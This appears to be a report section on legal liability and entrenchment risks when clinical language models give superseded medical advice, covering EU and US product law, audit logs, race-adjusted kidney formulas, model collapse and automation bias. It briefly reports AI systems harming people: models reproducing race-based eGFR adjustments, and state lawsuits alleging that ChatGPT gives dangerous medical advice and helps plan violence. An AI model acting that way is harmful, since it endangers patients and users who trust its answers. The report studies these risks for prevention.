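A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself. If a pharmacist reports that the product is still quoting the 2004 blood-sugar limit and nobody removes the document, a plaintiff can easily describe the hospital's own failure to a jury. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise hospitals to assess each tool's liability risk separately and monitor the tool accordingly. Superseded advice deserves a high risk rating because staff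 who trained under the old standard may not notice the error.

A patient who follows a chatbot's advice at home has no clinician to sue. She could claim that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective. Product liability is often strict, which means she has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness.

American courts have long distinguished defective products from wrong information. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), a nursing student injured herself with a remedy from a textbook, and a federal court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

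The court treated aviation charts differently in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), holding a publisher strictly liable even though it had accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly to perform a task.

A clinical language model's general explanation of how insulin works resembles a textbook, but a dose for a particular patient is closer to an aeronautical chart. For the dose, *Brocklesby* suggests that the developer couldn't escape liability by showing that it had copied an official source faithfully. But no court has to accept the analogy, and the developer could reply that a doctor reads and judges the answer before acting, while a pilot in cloud may have to trust the chart.

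A federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in a 2025 chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge allowed product claims about the app's design but distinguished them from claims about the ideas in its conversations. Under that approach, a patient would have a stronger claim over the lack of a filter for withdrawn guidelines than over the outdated advice itself.

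She may also have to prove that a safer design was possible. Most states require this for complex products, and the requirement is hard to apply to AI, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by JD Supra. Proving it may be easier for superseded advice than for most AI errors. If the product retrieved a withdrawn document, the safer design is the same product with validity dates. If the old advice came from the model's weights, her lawyers would have to show that better training or checking would have prevented it.

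Disclaimers give companies limited protection. A notice that answers are "not medical advice" carries little weight if the company markets the product to doctors for treatment decisions. In the United Kingdom, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. American states vary in how far they enforce such waivers, and a patient who never used the product hasn't agreed to its terms.

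Contracts matter more between the hospital and its supplier, because they decide who bears the final cost. Mello and Guha say that negotiating licences carefully is an important way for hospitals to reduce their risk. To cover outdated advice, the contract should set a deadline for importing revised guidelines and removing old ones, require the supplier to report known errors, give the hospital access to logs, and state who pays if the supplier misses the deadline. If a hospital signs a promise to check every answer but gives its doctors no time to do so, it accepts a risk it can't control.

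### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's new liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Software is explicitly a product under the new directive, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds an exempt open-source model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

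The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) limits what counts as a product: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product." This follows an earlier case about health advice. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The Court of Justice of the EU held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the inaccurate article didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

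A developer could argue that outdated medical advice is information too. The patient could reply that the software produced the answer for her case when it ran, and that the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger if the model calculated a dose than if the product displayed a guideline paragraph word for word. No court has decided this question.

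A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a newer version exists. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including a faulty update or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. A cloud supplier that can replace its guidance collection at any time keeps that control.

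It is uncertain whether a missing guideline revision counts as a missing safety update. The directive's articles refer generally to updates "necessary to maintain safety", but the preamble mainly discusses cybersecurity and says the directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. Still, people are surely entitled to expect that a product sold as current won't recommend a practice withdrawn years ago because it killed patients.

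A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. This is stricter than the rule for doctors. A month after NICE-SUGAR, a doctor could have pleaded that the guideline hadn't changed, but a manufacturer could hardly have claimed that the danger was undiscoverable. The patient would still have to prove that a product that matched the official guideline was defective, which would be difficult.

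Several companies can be liable for the same injury, such as the developer of a model and the supplier that built a clinical product on it. A doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient, and no contract term can limit the patient's claim. Under the preamble, companies also can't avoid liability by providing a long list of warnings.

Hospitals may also count as manufacturers. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the preamble mentions products made for publicly funded services. However, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian business blog, argues that merely using AI internally doesn't make a firm a manufacturer. A hospital that assembles its own retrieval system, or substantially modifies a supplier's, should therefore ask a lawyer whether it has become one.

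The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctions, or if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, such as a legal requirement to have a log.

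A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

Each EU member state must write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and 12 other states as having drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since adopted its law and published it in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had no government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

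In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company, but judges have to read existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps its 1987 Act, and it is unsettled whether that Act covers software supplied on its own.

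### Lawsuits so far

No reported judgment appears to depend on a language model's outdated medical advice. Cases about ordinary clinical software may offer some guidance, but no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

The largest public cases concern chatbot safety more broadly. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia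 in September.

The eight suits rest on consumer protection law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). The states therefore have to prove that OpenAI misled or harmed consumers in ways those laws forbid, but don't have to prove malpractice in a particular patient's care. A similar claim could succeed against a company that advertised "always current" guidance while knowing its product kept returning withdrawn documents. These suits don't appear to make that allegation.

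In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article for this, which also mentions referrals to the doctors' regulator over misuse of AI. The claims are allegations, and many will probably settle before a judge rules.

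### Records that let a court reconstruct an answer

A claim may reach court years after the model gave its answer, when the supplier has retired that model and the guideline has changed again. Running a newer model on the same question proves little about what the old one answered. Asking a model to explain its earlier answer also proves little, because it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original output.

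The version log of the product is the starting point, but a court also needs evidence of what the people involved knew.

| What the court has to decide | Record that helps |
|---|---|
| What the clinician saw and which advice the product had available | The version log, the answer as it appeared on screen and the archived guidance collection |
| What competent care was that day | Archived guidelines, local protocols and the main trials, with publication dates |
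| Whether anyone knew of the fault | Test results, staff reports and supplier notices, with dates of receipt |
| Why the clinician accepted or rejected the advice | A short note in the patient's record |
| What treatment the patient received | Orders, doses and test results |

The clinician's note should give a medical reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians be able to justify following or rejecting the system's advice on grounds other than that the system gave it. A note on every routine answer would waste time, so a hospital could ask for one only when the clinician overrides the system or departs from a guideline.

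The court also has to trust that nobody edited the log after the injury. One safeguard is to give each entry a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the entry changes. If r is the text of entry n and H is the hash function, the software stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ).

Each code depends on the one before, so altering an old entry invalidates every later code. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to an outside party.

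Under the EU directive, a patient generally has to sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Deadlines differ outside the EU, and claims for children can start much later. Privacy law may limit how long hospitals can keep patients' conversations, so each hospital needs a written retention schedule.

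Detailed records can also hurt the organisation that keeps them. A failed test from March is damaging evidence if the hospital was still using the same version in June. Reed Smith warn that in many EU countries, even emails with the company's own lawyers may have to be disclosed. But deleting the test results wouldn't make the product safer, and a company that can't produce evidence when a court orders it to may face a presumption that its product was defective.

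The patient with brain damage could use the log to work out whom to sue. If it shows that the product retrieved the withdrawn 2004 statement, the fault may lie with whoever maintained the collection. If the product retrieved only the current range and still answered 80 to 110, the fault more likely lies with the model's developer and the supplier that tested it. If the answer on screen was 140 to 180 but the nurse used an old paper protocol, her claim is against the hospital.

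## Preventing models from prolonging superseded practice

A lawsuit deals with one patient's injury, but a clinical language model could also do slower damage by keeping a superseded practice in use at many hospitals or by making it harder to notice that a current practice is wrong. This damage, called entrenchment, could happen in at least five ways, some with much better evidence than others.

| How old practice could persist | Best evidence so far | Kind of evidence |
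|---|---|---|
| Old advice is common in training text | Models from 2023 and 2024 still adjusted kidney estimates for race | Observation |
| Model-written notes train later models | Rare findings vanish from generated reports | Simulation |
| Clinicians defer to the model | Biased AI predictions lower doctors' accuracy on written cases | Experiment |
| One supplier's error reaches many hospitals | Reasoning about shared software | Theory |
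| Fewer doctors depart from standard practice | Reasoning about missing data | Theory |

### Refuted claims before language models

Researchers kept supporting refuted medical claims long before chatbots existed. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, tracked citations of two observational studies from 1993 that suggested that vitamin E greatly benefits the heart. Large randomised trials contradicted the claim, but papers kept citing the studies with approval. The same happened with claims that beta-carotene protects against cancer and oestrogen against Alzheimer's disease. Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen responded to the trials by pointing to possible biases and to differences between the patients, but papers that still favoured beta-carotene did not address the contrary evidence.

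Clinicians are also slow to abandon superseded practices, as American intensive care units were with tight blood-sugar control. A model prolongs a practice only if the practice lasts longer than it would have without the model, so finding an old practice in a hospital that uses a model doesn't show that the model prolonged it.

### Race-adjusted kidney estimates

Training text contains more about older research than newer, as the counts of Cochrane titles showed. Vladika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes cited specific Cochrane reviews to support their answers, and many of those reviews were a decade old. Kidney function is a clearer case because American specialists changed the formula for estimating it on a known date.

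Laboratories calculate eGFR, the estimate of kidney function, from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The first widely used formula, from 1999, also included race, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. The 2009 version has the form

eGFR = μ × min(S/σ, 1)^β₁ × max(S/σ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black),

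where S is the creatinine level, σ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to data. The race multiplier ε was 1.159. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 52 got 60, just high enough to miss the usual cut-off for chronic kidney disease.

In 2021 a group led by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula refitted without race. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that race is a social category rather than a biological variable, and that the earlier race multiplier had artificially raised the results of people of African descent.

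How much the change matters depends on the patients. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reclassified one in three of its Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. In a general sample of Amsterdam adults, the old and new formulas agreed at least 98.9% of the time on who had chronic kidney disease, according to *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*. Most of those adults presumably had kidney function well above the cut-off. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports little effect on doses of diabetes drugs or on who could take them.

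Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. When asked only how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes included race, and some answers justified this by claiming that Black people have different muscle mass. Because this didn't happen in every run, a tester who asked only once could have missed it.

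Both OpenAI models' answers may reflect only an early training cutoff rather than entrenchment. The models' training text mostly ended in September 2021, the month the American group published its final report, so they could hardly have learned the new formula.

Later models give a better test. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients and asked three models to estimate each one's kidney function. Taking logarithms turns the kidney function formula into a sum, so an ordinary regression on the models' answers recovers the multiplier each model was in effect using.

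| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 formula | none | 92.7 |
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, almost three years after the change, and its multiplier was larger than the one specialists had dropped, so an early cutoff can't explain the result. Every prompt stated the patient's race, which may have led the models to use it, but Gemini received the same information and hardly used it. GPT-4 and Claude also overestimated kidney function so badly on average (last column) that a doctor should use a calculator instead of either model.

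*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* puts the questions from Omiye and colleagues to two medical models from Google. The newer model, Med-PaLM 2, properly answered the questions about lung capacity and brain size, but some of the earlier faults remained.

There seems to be no published test of the kidney formula on 2026 models. Newer reasoning models still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes in medical cases, according to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, but that is a different fault. A hospital can check the product it uses in an afternoon by submitting pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race.

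The check should look for the race multiplier, not the year of the formula. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 formula but doesn't report separate values for Black people, according to *CYSTATIN C*. A model that uses the 2009 formula without the multiplier may therefore be current in Europe even if it is out of date in the United States.

Old practice can also enter a model through patient records. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* describes a system built on records from 2009 to 2018. The system mainly used the 2009 formula because doctors at the time had acted on its results. The researchers reran the analysis with the 2021 formula. A developer who skipped that step could pass on the old multiplier without using any old guidelines.

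### Training on notes that models wrote

In 2024, 31.5% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had introduced generative AI into clinical work, and another 24.7% planned to do so soon, according to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Model-drafted notes stay in patients' records, which developers may later use to train new models.

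He and colleagues simulated where this could lead. They trained a language model on real notes, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new notes alone. They did this four times. When they started from 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model misses a dangerous finding and reports that all is well, tripled to 40%.

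This was a worst case, because a sensible developer wouldn't train only on model output, and one of the models, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Mixing in real notes and filtering out poor ones preserved most of the variety, while generating more synthetic notes did not.

He and colleagues didn't test superseded advice, but a new recommendation is rare in medical text at first, so repeated retraining might lose it the way it lost fractures.

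A little algebra helps to separate a delay from a permanent block. Suppose that each new model learns only from text written since the last one, that the last model wrote a share s of that text, and that every human author has switched to the new advice. Let x be the share of text that gives the old advice. If a model repeats old and new advice in the proportions it learned, the share in the next round is

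x′ = s × x.

If x is 60% and s is one half, the share of old advice falls to 30%, then 15%, then 7.5%, so the model slows the move away from it but doesn't stop it.

A model that always gives the more common answer instead repeats the old advice in everything it writes while x is above one half, so x′ = s. If models write more than half of all new text, x never falls below one half, and the old advice persists even though no human has repeated it since the reversal. These assumptions are crude, because developers filter their training text and many would deliberately add the current guideline. But the example shows why a developer needs to know the share of model-written text.

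### People and models learning from each other

A feedback loop can form when people take their beliefs from a model that learns from them. Qiu, He and colleagues studied this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) with a theorem, a simulation and real chats, none of them about medicine.

In the theorem, N − 1 people and one model try to estimate an unknown number, and all of them keep making noisy measurements of it. The model gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's estimate a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own. If

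(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes certain of a wrong number. The cause is double counting. A person's opinion goes into the model and comes back looking like independent support. Confidence from these echoes grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only in a straight line, so the measurements never catch up. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Doctors have some protection that the theorem leaves out, because they can all read the same large trial directly instead of learning its result through the model. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each member's view less weight as a group grows, which makes the condition harder to meet than it looks.

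In the simulation, 100 agents run by GPT-4.1 Nano consulted an "authority" whose only information was the agents' beliefs. Opinion ended up near one extreme on all four topics, which came from an online debating forum. The agents never received outside evidence, and using the same small model for every role could by itself produce agreement.

Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The trend turned downwards when new GPT versions arrived, though not on every measure. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call the evidence early-stage. Even a clear fall in variety wouldn't show that people had come to believe something false.

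### What clinicians do with a model's advice

Old advice harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes that more likely. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite several works on this bias, including Jabbour and colleagues' *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). In that experiment, clinicians correctly diagnosed 73.0% of written cases on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

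That AI sorted patients into diagnoses and did not converse, and its errors did not involve outdated advice. Staff trained under the old standard may be even less likely to notice outdated advice than the errors that AI made.

Deference can also help, because a doctor who follows the model will drop an old practice sooner if the model is current. Updating one product could change the advice within a day at every hospital that uses it.

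The best support for this comes from the Google team's own experiment with doctors. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 written cases, one physician per case. They then saw a plan that Gemini 3 Flash had written using web search, and could revise their own. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On specialist cases, it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The AI's advice raised the rating of 51 plans and lowered that of six.

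This study provides limited evidence about de-adoption. It had no control group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from a second look. An AI grader scored the plans against detailed checklists, a method that favors long answers. None of the 200 cases was selected because its guidance had changed.

The physicians improved their plans mainly by adding things such as tests, treatments and referrals, whereas de-adoption means leaving something out. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite other work in which language models recommended broader testing and more referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost. An assistant with that tendency could speed up the adoption of new practices while doing little to end old ones.

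Better treatment plans don't always lead to better health either. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which an AI assistant in primary care improved treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

The physicians did screen the AI's suggestions, and one refused to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. But they left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases and only 7.5% of specialist ones, so they seem to have relied on the AI most where they knew least. This is sensible when the advice is good, but it also means that a family doctor covering a hospital ward is more likely than an intensive-care specialist to accept the superseded blood-sugar target of 80 to 110 mg/dL.

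### Malpractice law and the loss of independent evidence

Hospitals that share one product will miss the same revisions. Suppose that 100 hospitals keep their own protocols and each has a 5% chance of missing a revision. About five will be out of date, and their neighbours can tell them so. If all 100 use one product with the same 5% chance, usually none will be out of date, but one time in 20 all of them will be. The average number of errors is the same, but when the product misses a revision, no neighbouring hospital will be following a different protocol and able to point out the error.

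Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, call such uniformity a diagnostic monoculture and argue that malpractice law could bring it about. Once a machine diagnoses some condition better than doctors do, a hospital that doesn't use it falls below the standard of care. A doctor who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong faces serious legal trouble, so few will do so. Hospitals then need fewer specialists and train fewer. Eventually almost all patient data come from the machine's decisions.

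At that point the machine has no new data to learn from. If it always recommends a particular drug for a cancer, nobody collects new data on radiation or discovers that radiation would have been better for some patients. Froomkin and colleagues expect cost-cutting to push hospitals the same way even if the law does not.

A calculation shows how quickly the evidence thins out. Take records of 30,000 patients and a standard practice that raises deaths from 24.9% to 27.5%, the rates in NICE-SUGAR. If n₁ patients received an alternative and n₂ the standard, the standard error of the difference between their death rates is about

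√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the overall death rate. If 10% of patients got the alternative, the difference of 2.6 points is about three standard errors, which somebody would probably notice. If only 1% did, it is about one standard error and looks like chance.

Froomkin and colleagues call this part of their article its most speculative. They worry that the machine might stop improving without anyone being able to tell, but they don't argue that it must get worse.

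The strongest reply is that medicine can find its mistakes through randomised trials, which vary treatment on purpose, as NICE-SUGAR did for tight glucose control. It doesn't depend on doctors occasionally departing from standard practice, and comparisons based on those departures mislead anyway, because doctors choose alternatives for unusual patients. A model's advice and the records it learns from would keep reinforcing a mistake only if doctors became so sure of the model that they stopped running such trials.

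In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz disputes Froomkin and colleagues' legal argument, saying that better average performance doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to rely on an AI. Berz argues that the duty arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor can understand enough about it to judge the case at hand. In an experiment, mock jurors penalised doctors for rejecting standard AI advice, which gives Froomkin and colleagues some support but doesn't settle the law.

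A commentary from Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, objects to a draft of the article on the grounds that the danger is far off, since doctors still decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. That holds for a tumour that a pathologist can examine, but it is less reassuring for a treatment whose harm shows up only as a few extra deaths per hundred patients.

Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies. Keeping a control group of patients treated without AI would be unethical if the AI is better. Competing models could check each other, as forecasters combine several models of a hurricane, but high fixed costs and exclusive data favour a single supplier. They settle on a legal standard that requires both the use of AI and a doctor's meaningful review of its output. They admit this would be expensive and might still not produce enough independent data.

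The Google experiment, in which physicians committed to a plan before seeing the AI's, suggests an easier partial solution. A hospital could ask its physicians to do the same in a small random share of non-urgent cases. It would collect independent judgements without depriving any patient of the model's advice.

### What to monitor

The most direct measure is how often clinicians use a withdrawn treatment before and after its withdrawal, in wards with the model and wards without it. Let A₀ and A₁ be the shares of eligible patients who get the treatment before and after in wards with the model, and B₀ and B₁ the same shares elsewhere. The model's apparent effect is

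(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

In an invented example, use of the old treatment falls from 40% to 25% where staff have the model and from 42% to 20% where they don't. The difference between these changes is −15 − (−22) = +7 percentage points, so the old treatment lasts longer where staff have the model. If each of the four percentages is based on 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points, and more if patients in the same ward receive similar care.

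The comparison assumes that both groups of wards would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Staff should check that the two groups' trends ran in parallel before the withdrawal. Introducing the model in randomly chosen wards first is better still. The measure also has to capture the practice itself, which for tight glucose control is the target on the insulin order.

A hospital should also record how long the product takes to change its answers after a revision. Staff can add a few questions about the revised advice to their daily check of the product, and note when the panel published the revision, when the new document entered the collection, and when at least 95% of answers gave the new advice. If the document was added promptly but the answers were slow to change, the old advice probably comes from the model's weights or from another document. Staff should also count revisions that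 the product hasn't yet picked up, because leaving them out makes the average delay look too short.

Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the model is usually right or that nobody checks it. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 answers and find 20 that gave superseded advice. Clinicians overrode 5 of those 20 and 30 of the other 980. The overall rate of 3.5% looks unremarkable, even though clinicians failed to override three-quarters of the outdated answers. The hospital should report override rates separately for outdated answers and for all others, and break both down by whether the clinician was working in their own specialty.

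The record system should label any text a model drafted, noting the model's version and whether a clinician changed the text. Developers can then exclude that text from training or limit its share of the training data, and researchers can check whether an old recommendation keeps reappearing in model-drafted notes. The label has to stay with the text when someone copies it into a new note.
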